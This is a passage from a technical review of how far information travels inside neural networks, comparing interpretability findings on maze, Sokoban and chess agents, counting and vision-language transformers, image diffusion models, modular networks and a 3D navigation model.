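A control with eleven randomly chosen channels instead measured the average change in move probabilities over the whole maze. For the cheese channels, this change was 1.26% when the cheese position was random and 0.88% when it matched. For the random channels, it was 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese position made a clear difference only in the cheese channels, but about 70% of their effect remained when the position matched. Mini and colleagues point out that this average doesn't distinguish many small changes from a few decisive ones.

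Some of this locality follows from the architecture. An earlier blog post on the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, explains that the network has no attention and no layers that connect all positions until the end. At the edited layer, cheese in one corner of the picture can affect only activations in that part of the grid. But the final layers combine all positions, so the architecture would allow distant cheese to influence the mouse as much as nearby cheese.

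A later experiment on the same network suggests that it usually doesn't. In a maze without walls, adding cheese strongly changed the mouse's preferred moves near the cheese but had little effect far away. Linear probes could detect the cheese almost perfectly from most layers, even when the mouse was far from it. This doesn't show that the information had reached the mouse's position, because a probe that reads a whole layer can detect the cheese at the cheese's own position. The behavioural evidence consists of maps of the preferred moves for a few cheese positions, without a near fraction or a baseline.

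The architecture alone doesn't explain why nearby cheese matters more. Mini and colleagues studied 13 networks of the same design, each trained with the cheese in a region of a different size. They used regressions to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. More steps between the fork and the cheese made success less likely in all 13 networks. With the number of steps held constant, a greater straight-line distance made success less likely in nine networks, had no effect in three and made it more likely in one. In all 13, the mouse was also less likely to reach cheese far from the top-right corner, which reflects where the cheese had been in training. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, so some of the variation may be noise.

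### Sokoban routes stored square by square

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent has three convolutional layers with memory and 3 × 3 windows, and it runs them three times before each move.

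Linear probes were trained to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. A probe given only the square's own activation did almost as well as one given the activations of the surrounding 3 × 3 block. For probes given the raw board instead, using the 3 × 3 block helped a lot. The network therefore seems to store each part of its future route at the corresponding square.

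To test whether the agent uses these stored routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

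| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates varied widely. In the levels that tested the agent's route, the standard deviation was more than 30 percentage points, so some vectors must have redirected the agent quite often. The contrast is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

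These edits touch only a few squares but change a route across the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen in a Sokoban network of the same general kind. Some channels hold future moves, and the convolution weights between them encode the change in position that each move causes. Repeated convolutions extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so a different route can form.

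A near fraction for such a network would depend heavily on when the experimenter measured it. Immediately after an edit, the effect could reach only adjacent squares through these weights. After many repetitions, it could cover the whole route, even though every step was local.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, which suggests that repeated use of the same module isn't essential for planning. But the ResNet is convolutional too, and the game has local rules, because what happens to a square depends on its neighbours. They looked for information stored at individual squares for this reason. Their results can't separate the effect of the convolutions from that of the game.

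### A chess transformer

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer transformer from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, with 109 million parameters and no convolutions. Each of the 64 squares has its own token, and any token can attend to any other. The researchers used only the part that chooses a move from a single position, without the engine's usual search through future positions.

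They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied one square's activation from the altered board into a run on the original board and measured how much the odds of the correct move fell.

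In early layers, the altered square mattered most. Around layer 10, the most important square was the third-move target, where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply. Patching it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered them by .55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. In late layers, the target square of the first move mattered most.

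Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that appears to carry information from the third-move target to the first-move target. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When they blocked information from leaving the third-move target through the heads for the piece that would land there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

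Whether this counts as causal locality depends on what "near" means. The effects concentrate on a few squares linked by the rules of chess, but a rook's move can link squares on opposite edges of the board. Jenner and colleagues don't report how the effects vary with distance on the board.

The network also has a soft spatial bias based on how pieces move. Each square's position encoding is a list of 64 binary values that mark the squares some piece could reach from there in one move. A central square has 35 such neighbours out of 63, so a near fraction that used this neighbourhood would have a baseline of .56 for that square. The output stage is also local. The score for a move depends only on the final activations of its start and end squares, so the network must bring the relevant information to those squares by the last layer. However, an extra component adjusts the attention scores using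 the state of the whole board.

Later work shows that the pattern depends on the puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found effects from the squares of moves as far ahead as the seventh, but their size varied greatly between sets of puzzles. The attention head from layer 12 was the most important head in one set but played a weaker role in the others. Jenner and colleagues had already found weaker effects in puzzles where the opponent's reply doesn't land on the same square as the first move. Such puzzles made up 17% of their selection, compared with 53% of the original collection.

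*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles where the network gives the correct move only a residual probability, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An influence that patching can detect may therefore not decide the move.

### Counting objects in a picture

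Unlike chess and Sokoban, counting does not tie information to particular squares, because an object adds one to the total wherever it is. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. Each shape filled either one patch or a row of three, and the network learned to count them perfectly.

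The main example is a pair of pictures, one containing objects A and B and the other containing only A. Each of six experiments copied activations from one picture's run into the same layer of the other's run.

| Activation copied | Direction | Change in the count | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object B | Two objects to one | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Empty patches at B's position | One object to two | 2 to 1 | Early |
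| Object A | Two objects to one | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Object A | One object to two | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| Class token | Two objects to one | 1 to 2 | Final |
| Class token | One object to two | 2 to 1 | Final |

The early-layer results are unsurprising, because copying B's activation before much information has moved between patches is almost the same as pasting B into the picture. The middle-layer results are more informative. Object A is in both pictures, so replacing its activation in one with its activation from the other should make no difference if the activation describes only A. But the count changed to match the picture the activation came from, so by the middle layers A's patch must have held some information about the rest of that picture.

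That information was incomplete. In a picture with three objects, Huang and Chang removed two and gave the remaining one the activation it had in the full picture. The count rose from one to two in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), but never to three. In a test with four objects, restoring one object's activation raised the count from one to two, and restoring a second raised it to three in layers 6 and 7. Restoring three never brought it back to four. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of pictures.

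Linear probe accuracy did not match the effect of copying tokens. In the middle layers, copying the object patches could change the answer, but probes recovered the total from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes recovered the total from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer had any effect. Probes on the class token also reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, long before copying it could change the answer.

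The loss of influence in the last layers partly follows from the network's design. The classifier reads its answer from the class token, so an object patch can affect the answer only if a later attention layer passes on its content. After the last attention layer, the patch can't affect the answer, even if it still holds information. Huang and Chang suggest that attention gathers the count from the object patches in the middle layers and writes it to the class token, but they call this account preliminary. They don't measure how patches influence one another at different distances.

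### Removing objects from vision-language models

A vision-language model turns a picture into tokens and passes them to a language model along with a question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, asked whether such models need the exact locations of two objects to identify how they are arranged. They tested the models on 614 photographs of paired objects with two tasks, drawing a box around each object and choosing the correct relation from four options, such as "left of" or "behind".

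They replaced the tokens that overlapped one object with an average token calculated from many other pictures. In some runs they shrank or widened the replaced area by one token on each side. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the replaced tokens overlapped the target, the object whose position the question asks about. The location score averages success at three levels of strictness.

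| Tokens replaced | Share of the picture | Target located | Relation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Target, area shrunk | 2.2% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Target, exact area | 4.2% | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| Target, area widened | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| Random, as many as in the widened area | 6.7% | 83.3% | 94.5% |

Removing the target's tokens almost destroyed the model's ability to draw a box around it, but barely affected its answers about the relation. Removing tokens from a wider area lowered accuracy on relations by 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 points for the random control. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs the objects' approximate locations but not their exact boundaries.

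This conclusion rests mainly on Qwen. The smaller of the two LLaVA models tested did no better than guessing on the relation questions, with 24.8% correct, and the larger answered 40.2% correctly.

They also attribute precise location to tokens inside the object, but removing only the inner tokens left the location score unchanged, so the tokens near the edge must be enough to draw the box. This result agrees better with *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which found that an object's tokens jointly mark its boundaries and that their internal arrangement matters little.

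The model may answer correctly after the removal for several reasons. The image encoder mixes information between patches before the experimenter replaces any tokens, and there is separate evidence that its spatial information extends into the background. The other object also remains visible, and its position may suggest where the missing one was. The model might also detect the position of the block of identical average tokens that replaced the object.

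Another intervention gives some support to the last of these explanations. Liu and colleagues used attention knockout, which Neo and others had also applied to vision-language models, to stop all text tokens from attending to an object's tokens. When they did this in every layer, Qwen's accuracy fell on both tasks, and by more than when they blocked random tokens. The larger LLaVA model's accuracy on relations dropped towards chance. Replacing the object's tokens had removed its content but lowered the models' accuracy on this task only slightly. Unlike replacement, knockout also stops the text tokens from getting information about where the gap is. But blocking attention may disrupt the computation in other ways, so this result isn't conclusive.

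In a third test, they copied the output of one attention head at a time from a run on the original photograph into a run on the same photograph with the target painted out. In Qwen, the ten heads that restored the most performance on location and the ten that restored the most on relations had only two heads in common. However, switching off the heads that mattered for location also strongly reduced accuracy on relations, so the two abilities are not independent.

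### Why these networks can't isolate the bias

These networks differ in their tasks as well as in the strength of their locality bias, so comparing them doesn't establish that stronger biases produce more local effects.

| Network | Built-in spatial bias | What the task connects |
|---|---|---|
| Maze and Sokoban agents | Hard, through small convolution windows | Adjacent squares |
| Chess transformer | Soft, through a list of squares one move away | Squares linked by legal moves |
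| Counting transformer | No built-in preference for short distances | All objects, wherever they are |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Soft, through horizontal and vertical offsets | Two objects at any distance |

In the games, the bias suits the task, so either the bias or the task could lead a network to learn the same pattern of information use. The counting network has no built-in preference for short distances, and its task doesn't reward one. The most informative combinations, such as a convolutional network that counts or a plain transformer that plays Sokoban, are missing. HRM and TRM come closest, since they solve mazes without a hard bias, but their near fractions may come largely from the disturbed cell itself.

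The most influential site also shifts across layers in the chess and counting networks. It ends at the position the network's output is computed from, which is the move's target square in the chess network and the class token in the counting network. Comparing layer 10 across networks could therefore reflect how each produces its output more than how it handles distance.

The studies also measure effects on different scales, so a 40% rate of changed moves, a fall of 1.88 in log odds and a count that goes from one to two can't be converted into one another. None of the studies reports the share of an effect that falls within a fixed distance. The networks also differ in size and training. The maze network has 3.5 million parameters, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B has several billion. The maze network learned by trial and error, and the chess network learned from examples of search by an earlier chess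 engine.

A fair test on Sokoban would be to train a convolutional agent and a plain transformer on the same levels until both solved the same number, then edit the same squares in both and compare how the effects spread with distance.

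## Controlled training: changing the architecture or the data

Comparing networks that differ in only one respect can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data. Researchers have used such comparisons to debate why image diffusion models come to rely on nearby pixels as they learn to remove noise. Some attribute this to the convolutional architecture and others to the training images.

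### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

To train a diffusion model, the experimenter mixes each picture with random noise, and the network learns to predict the clean picture from the mixture:

noisy picture = √α × clean picture + √(1 − α) × noise

A value of α near 1 means almost no noise, and a value near 0 means almost pure noise. The model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps.

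For a finite training set, we can write down the predictor with the lowest possible average squared error. It is a weighted average of the training pictures. A picture's weight depends on the distance between the noisy picture and a copy of the training picture scaled by √α:

weight ∝ exp(−squared distance / 2σ²), where σ² = 1 − α

Suppose the squared distance to picture A is 2 less than the squared distance to picture B. A then gets about 7 times B's weight at σ² = .5, and about 22,000 times B's weight at σ² = .1. The prediction therefore approaches the nearest training picture as the noise falls. Each step moves the noisy picture closer to that training picture, and the process ends with an exact copy.

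Diffusion models can produce new pictures, so they can't have learned this perfect denoiser. Something must stop them, and locality is one candidate.

### Local rules that predict a network's pictures

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, calculated the best denoiser under two restrictions that convolutions impose. Locality means that the prediction for a pixel depends only on a square patch around it. Equivariance means that the same rule applies at every position. They call the resulting formula an equivariant local score machine. It compares the patch around each pixel with every patch in the training set, then averages the central pixels of those training patches, giving the closest matches the most weight.

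Pixels that are far apart can then match different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic of patches. In the simplest example, the training set is one all-black picture and one all-white picture, and the perfect denoiser can generate only those two. With 3 × 3 patches, the local formula can generate any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the block around it. Equivariance without locality would give only shifted copies of the training pictures.

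To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained a small ResNet and a U-Net, both convolutional networks without attention. A U-Net shrinks the picture and then enlarges it. They left out normalisation layers because those can carry information across the whole picture. They then gave each network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r² for 100 pictures, where 1 means a perfect match. It also includes the perfect, copying denoiser for comparison.

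| Training pictures | ResNet, local theory | ResNet, copying | U-Net, local theory | U-Net, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | .94 | .61 | .89 | .70 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | .94 | .68 | .93 | .80 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | .95 | .42 | .90 | .41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | .96 | .47 | .90 | .55 |

A version of the theory without equivariance, which compares each patch only with training patches from the same position, best matched the U-Net trained on faces. The theory also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing ensures that the trousers have two legs.

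But the theory doesn't predict the size of the patch. At each time step, Kamb and Ganguli tried a range of sizes and kept the one that best matched the trained network. The best size shrank as the noise fell, ending at 3 × 3 pixels. The match is still strong evidence that the networks behave locally, because fitting one number per step could not reproduce the thousands of values in a picture unless the formula were largely right.

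This is much weaker evidence that the wiring made the networks local. The ResNet's wiring limits each prediction to a 17 × 17 area of a 32 × 32 picture, while the U-Net's lets it use the whole picture. Neither range explains why a network would use a 3 × 3 patch. Kamb and Ganguli acknowledge that they can't predict the patch sizes in advance. They suggest that a network may use the largest patch for which it can represent the denoiser efficiently.

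They also tested a publicly available U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR10. Attention could have connected any two positions in this network, but the local theory still predicted much of its output, with a median r² of .77 compared with .48 for copying, although they reused the patch sizes from the ResNet. The network also contains convolutions, so the result doesn't show whether it would have been as local without them.

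### The case for pixel correlations

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the networks learn from correlations between pixels how large an area to use when predicting each pixel. They start from the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser. A linear denoiser predicts each pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, using the same weights for every picture.

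The filter first splits the noisy picture into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary together across the training set. Apart from an overall scale factor, it then multiplies each pattern by

variance of the pattern / (variance of the pattern + variance of the noise)

and adds the patterns together again. It thus keeps the patterns that stand out from the noise and suppresses the rest.

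Suppose two pixels each have mean zero and variance 1, with a correlation of .9. The pattern in which they rise and fall together has variance 1.9, and the pattern in which they move in opposite directions has variance .1. If the noise has variance 1, the filter multiplies the first pattern by .66 and the second by .09. It therefore predicts each pixel as .37 times its own noisy value plus .28 times the other's. Without correlation, the weights would be .50 and 0. If the noise variance falls to .01, the weights for the correlated pixels become .95 and .04.

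The filter thus relies on correlated pixels when there is a lot of noise, and mostly on the pixel itself when there is little. Adjacent pixels in ordinary photographs are usually highly correlated, so the filter is local even though its formula doesn't include distance. Its reach shrinks as the noise falls, which could explain the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli had to fit.

Lukoianov and colleagues then compared gradients in two trained networks on CIFAR10, a U-Net without attention and a diffusion transformer, whose attention layers connect all patches. The gradients of the central pixel's prediction formed similar patterns in both networks, and these patterns resembled the Wiener filter.

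They also trained a network on pictures of faces that all had the same size and position. The gradient patterns were no longer compact squares and varied with the pixel's place in the face. A pixel near one eye, for example, was sensitive to distant pixels that correlated with it, including those around the other eye.

The most informative experiment kept the architecture fixed and changed the data. Lukoianov and colleagues added one random colour to every pixel in the same W-shaped region of each CIFAR10 picture. This left the average picture unchanged but made the pixels in the W vary together. When they trained a new U-Net on the edited pictures, a W appeared in its gradients at low noise levels, where the original network's gradients had been local.

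The Wiener filter shows why a faint edit is enough. Suppose the W covers 100 pixels and the added colour lies between −.1 and .1. This adds only .0033 to the variance of each pixel. But the 100 pixels change together, so the W pattern as a whole gains 100 times as much variance, or .33. If the noise variance is .01, the filter keeps about 97% of this pattern.

The same calculation suggests that each distant pixel has little influence. The 97% is spread over 100 pixels, so the W pattern gives each a weight of about .01. The plots show that the pattern exists, but they exaggerate its strength because Lukoianov and colleagues plotted the square root of the gradients in this experiment. A weight of .01 therefore looks a tenth as strong as a weight of 1, instead of a hundredth.

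### Predicting the same networks from the data

Lukoianov and colleagues also built their own predictor. For each pixel, it compares the noisy picture with the training pictures only at positions where the Wiener filter's weight is at least 2% of its maximum. In their tests on U-Nets without attention, it worked better than Kamb and Ganguli's square patches and better than a model by Niedoba and others, which takes its patch shapes from a trained network's gradients.

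| Predictor | CIFAR10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −.55 | .40 | .19 |
| Wiener filter alone | .41 | .82 | .47 |
| Square patches fitted to the network | .30 | .80 | .28 |
| Patch shapes measured in the network | .52 | .73 | .30 |
| Positions chosen from the data | .59 | .90 | .49 |
| Same architecture, trained again | .85 | .98 | .97 |

These are average r² values. The score of .30 for square patches on CIFAR10 is far below the .90 that Kamb and Ganguli reported for their U-Net. The two studies used different networks and different numbers of steps to generate each picture. Kamb and Ganguli's score fell from .90 to .82 when their U-Net took 20 steps instead of 150. The studies may also calculate r² differently. Kamb and Ganguli describe their values as correlations, but one value in this table is negative, which a squared correlation can't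 be.

The data-based predictor's result also depends on its 2% cut-off. In a separate test, changing the cut-off moved the predictor's score on CIFAR10 between .40 and .77, and the best cut-off differed between datasets. On digits, the predictor did only slightly better than the Wiener filter and far worse than a second copy of the network, so correlations between pairs of pixels leave much of what that network does unexplained.

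### What each side's evidence excludes

In the W experiment, the same convolutional wiring produced different patterns from different data, so the wiring alone does not determine which pixels a network uses. But the U-Net's wiring allowed every prediction to depend on the whole picture, so the W never required pixels that were out of reach. In Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet, no prediction can depend on pixels more than 8 positions away in either direction, whatever the correlations. The data can therefore shape the pattern only within the area that the wiring lets a prediction depend on.

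The data alone don't produce a local pattern either. The perfect denoiser is calculated entirely from the training pictures, yet Lukoianov and colleagues found that its gradients resemble those of trained networks only when there is a lot of noise. The Wiener filter avoids copying the training pictures because it has to be linear. Correlations in the data therefore produce a local pattern only if something restricts what the network can learn, but that restriction doesn't have to be a locality bias.

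Both sides measured sensitivity with gradients, so their results are evidence of structural locality. Gradients may predict the effects of interventions better than usual here, because earlier work found that trained diffusion models are close to linear at high noise levels. However, the plots depend on how the experimenter measures and displays the gradients. For the same network, Lukoianov and colleagues got very different patterns depending on whether they took gradients of its prediction of the noise or of the clean picture.

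Levine and Weiss (2026) replied to both sides in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* by training several U-Nets with different architectures on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. They then generated pictures from the same starting noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times, produced new, fairly realistic faces. A version with four shrinking steps, which let each prediction depend on a wider area of the picture, mostly copied training pictures. A version with two produced badly distorted faces.

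Two other versions kept the standard receptive field. One had fewer channels and produced blurred faces. The other treated opposite edges of the picture as adjacent, which removes the cues a network can use to locate a pixel. It generated pictures without regard to position. Levine and Weiss conclude that neither locality nor the data alone can explain the results, and that a model works well only if its architecture suits the pictures.

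Their experiment is good evidence that architecture affects the generated pictures, but it doesn't show where the networks use information, because they compared examples by eye and did not measure sensitivity at different distances. Adding a shrinking step also makes the network deeper, so it changes more than the receptive field. Their result is therefore compatible with a narrower claim in Lukoianov and colleagues' revised abstract, that architecture influences the quality of the pictures but serves mainly to capture locality patterns already in the data.

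Later theoretical work builds on both accounts. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) starts from Kamb and Ganguli's formula and looks for a more general description in which a few parameters summarise the training data. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) uses the correlation account to derive that masking parts of the pictures during training suppresses some correlations and should change how local the denoiser is. The derivation assumes a locally linear denoiser and data that follow a bell curve.

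An experimenter could properly separate the effects of architecture and data by training a U-Net, a ResNet with a small receptive field and a transformer on both the original and the W-edited pictures. Once all the networks removed noise equally well, they could change the colour at one end of the W and measure how the prediction changed at the other.

### Local connections in fully connected networks

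The networks in the diffusion dispute all have some spatial structure, since even the transformer divides the image into patches. Fully connected networks have no spatial structure, because every hidden unit receives every input through its own weight, and the network connects neighbouring pixels in the same way as distant ones.

In 2022, Ingrosso and Goldt trained small, fully connected networks to distinguish two classes of artificial inputs that differed in how far their correlations extended. The inputs had sharp edges, as natural images do. Many hidden units developed large weights only for a small group of adjacent input values, and together these groups covered the whole input, much like the shifted copies of a convolution's window. A network can therefore learn local connections without a built-in locality bias.

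Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the inputs with Gaussian (bell-curve) data that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. The units learned wave-like patterns that extended across the input instead of local weights, so pairwise correlations alone were not enough to produce local weights in this task.

This seems to conflict with the Wiener filter, since pairwise correlations are enough to make that filter local. The difference is probably due to the task. A denoiser has to predict each pixel separately, so its weights centre on that pixel and the ones that correlate with it. A hidden unit in a classifier doesn't have to predict a particular pixel, so if the statistics are the same everywhere and contain nothing beyond pairwise correlations, a wave across the whole input can be as useful as a local patch.

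These weights are better evidence than attention weights, because a first-layer unit with zero weight for a pixel cannot respond to that pixel. But they describe only the first layer, and the output combines all the hidden units.

### Separate modules and separate functions

The same question arises for modular networks, which have many connections within each module and few between modules. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) varied the number of connections between two modules to find out when each would specialise in its own part of a task.

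Each module had 100 neurons, all connected to one another, and received its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network had to report one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and one was even. The modules therefore had to communicate, but each needed to send only whether its digit was odd or even. The number of connections between the modules ranged from 1 to all 10,000 in each direction.

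Béna and Goodman measured structural separation with a standard quantity called Q, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected by chance. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, then in this network

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every connection exists and approaches .5 when there are none between the modules.

Functional separation is harder to define, so they used three measures. For the first, they passed each module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, froze the trained network, and retrained only the final connections to recognise either the module's own digit or the other module's. For the second, they searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised a given digit and counted how many were in each module. The third was how similar a module's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and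 the other changed.

They converted each result into a score:

specialisation = (result for own digit − result for other digit) / (sum of the two)

If the retrained connections recognised a module's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 10% of the time, the score would be .80. If recognition of the other digit rose to 60%, the score would fall to .20.

Specialisation increased with structural separation on all three measures, but not in proportion. On the bottleneck and activity measures, it began to rise only at extreme separation, when p fell below .01 (fewer than 100 connections in each direction). The weight measure rose more gradually, but not substantially until p was below about .11. At a moderate separation of Q = .35 (about 1,760 connections each way), there was little or no specialisation.

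This result is well controlled, because Béna and Goodman trained ten networks for each setting with the same task and modules. The training method included some random rewiring that varied with p, but removing it did not substantially change the results. A likely explanation is that nothing in the training discouraged a module from receiving more than it needed, so when there were enough connections to carry the other digit's identity, the network was not pushed to send only whether that digit was odd or even.

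The measures don't show what would happen if someone disturbed one module during a run. The bottleneck and activity measures are readouts, so they leave the network unchanged. Selecting weights does alter the network, but it shows which weights can recognise a digit after all the others have been removed, and the intact network may recognise the digit differently.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that tests that remove individual neurons can also miss functional separation. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks and looked for parts whose removal impaired one task but not another. In networks with the same smooth nonlinearity that Béna and Goodman used, groups of individual neurons scored .00 on an index of this separation for one pair of tasks. When Saha and colleagues instead removed combinations of activity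 across many neurons, the score rose to .37 or .47, depending on which combinations they allowed.

Béna and Goodman's networks might therefore have kept the digits separate in combinations of activity across both modules. That would not undermine their main result, because the functions would still not follow the wired boundary. Similarly, two functions in a 3D model may use the same object's activation without interfering with each other. A near fraction would not reveal this, because it adds up all the movement at each site.

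### How modules differ from distance

A network with two modules has only two distances, near within a module and far between modules, so information does not have to travel along a chain of neighbours. Reducing the number of connections between the modules limits how much information can pass between them, whereas a convolution mainly lengthens the path between distant sites.

We can still compare the wiring roughly. Suppose a width-3 convolution runs over a line of 100 sites, split into halves of 50. A single layer has only one of the 2,500 possible connections in each direction between the halves, the one linking the two sites at the border. The fraction of possible connections present, p, is therefore .0004, far below the level at which Béna and Goodman's modules began to specialise. For an attention layer with a soft bias, p is 1.

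Based on this comparison, a hard bias could encourage local use more reliably than a soft one. But the units within each half of the convolution are not densely connected, and stacking layers lets information cross the border and travel further. Béna and Goodman also removed connections entirely and did not test keeping them all but starting some with lower weights. Their experiment shows that partial separation can have almost no functional effect, but we can't determine from it how strong a distance preference would have to be to encourage local use.

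### Training for a chosen causal layout

Even if wiring doesn't guarantee where a network uses information, researchers can train for this directly. In 2022, Geiger and others introduced interchange intervention training, which uses activation patching as a training signal. The experimenter writes a simple causal model of the task, assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and trains the network to respond to changes in those parts as the causal model responds to changes in the matching variables.

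In Béna and Goodman's task, for example, suppose the rule is to report the first digit if both are odd or both are even, and the second digit otherwise. For the pair 3 and 8, the answer is 8. The experimenter chooses a few neurons to represent the variable "the first digit is odd". In a run on 4 and 7, those neurons should indicate that the first digit is even. The experimenter copies their activations into the run on 3 and 8. According to the causal model, the network should now report 3, because both digits count as even. If it doesn't, training adjusts its weights.

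The same method could impose causal locality on a 3D model. The experimenter would swap the lamp's activation for one from another scene and train the model to change its answers about nearby objects but not about the distant door. The experimenter must know in advance which answers should change. If the door's position depends on the lamp in some tasks, the training would teach the model to ignore useful information.

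Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. For each training example, the experimenter multiplies the gradients by a mask:

weight change = −learning rate × mask × gradient

A weight learns from an example if its mask is 1 and doesn't if its mask is 0. Cloud and others trained a network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, using masks to direct the digits 0 to 4 into one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 into the other. They also used masks to confine what a language model learned about a chosen subject to a part of the model that they could later delete.

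The masks apply only to learning, so every connection can still carry information when the network runs. A part that never learned from an example may respond to it anyway, so the experimenter has to check the result by removing parts of the trained network. Both methods can create a causal layout that the wiring doesn't require, but because the experimenter chooses the layout, neither shows what ordinary training would have produced.

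## Embodied systems: a 3D navigation model and robot policies

A robot may have to avoid a chair in front of it and then head for a door across the room. Designers therefore often give such systems the positions of objects and let training determine which objects matter. In MTU3D, one of these systems, attention favoured nearby objects but recovery patching stayed near the baseline. To interpret that result, we need to know where in MTU3D objects can exchange information.

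### How MTU3D chooses where to go

Zhu and colleagues built MTU3D to find things in unfamiliar buildings. The goal can be a category such as "chair", a description or a photograph. The model receives colour pictures and the depth of each pixel from the agent's camera, along with the camera's position.

A separate program divides each picture into regions. A network from the DINO family computes features from the colours, and a convolutional network computes features from the 3D points. MTU3D combines both sets of features into one vector per region, called an object query, and refines the queries in four layers, each with two attention steps.

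In the masked cross-attention step, a query collects features only from its surroundings. MTU3D's layers are modelled on those of an earlier system, PQ3D. In PQ3D, a query can attend only to features inside the outline that the previous layer predicted for its object (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Unifying 3D Vision-Language Understanding via Promptable Queries*). This is a hard restriction, but it follows the object's shape instead of a fixed distance. For example, the query for a long sofa can collect features from both ends of it, but the query for a mug can't collect any from the table underneath.

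The spatial self-attention step passes information between queries and uses their coordinates to do so. It is the only step in these layers that passes information between objects.

The model stores the refined queries in a memory bank. If the box around a newly seen object overlaps enough with a stored box, the model treats them as the same object and averages them. The new box has a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier views, so the tenth view of a table contributes a tenth of the average.

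The second part of MTU3D chooses a destination from the stored objects and the frontiers, which are points on the boundary between explored and unexplored space. Four more layers take in features of the scene and the goal, and pass information between these candidates through spatial self-attention. The model scores each candidate, and the agent goes to the one with the highest score, which is either an object the model has identified as the goal or a frontier from which the agent explores further.

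Zhu and colleagues trained the first part to detect objects, froze it, and then trained the second part on more than a million recorded routes. Miyanishi and Morimura call the boundary between the two parts the visual-to-grounding handoff, where grounding means matching a description to an object.

An object query may already contain information about distant things when it reaches this boundary, because the DINO network lets patches exchange information across the whole picture before the queries exist, and spatial self-attention then mixes the queries.

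### Distance and direction without a window

The MTU3D paper describes spatial self-attention in words but gives no formula. The formula that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022 is the origin of this line of designs:

attention weight ∝ σ(spatial score) × exp(content score)

The content score is the ordinary attention score, calculated from the two objects' activations. The spatial score is a weighted sum of the distance between the objects and the sines and cosines of two angles. The function σ turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1. The number can be tiny but is never exactly zero, so every object can still attend to every other, not only to those within a window.

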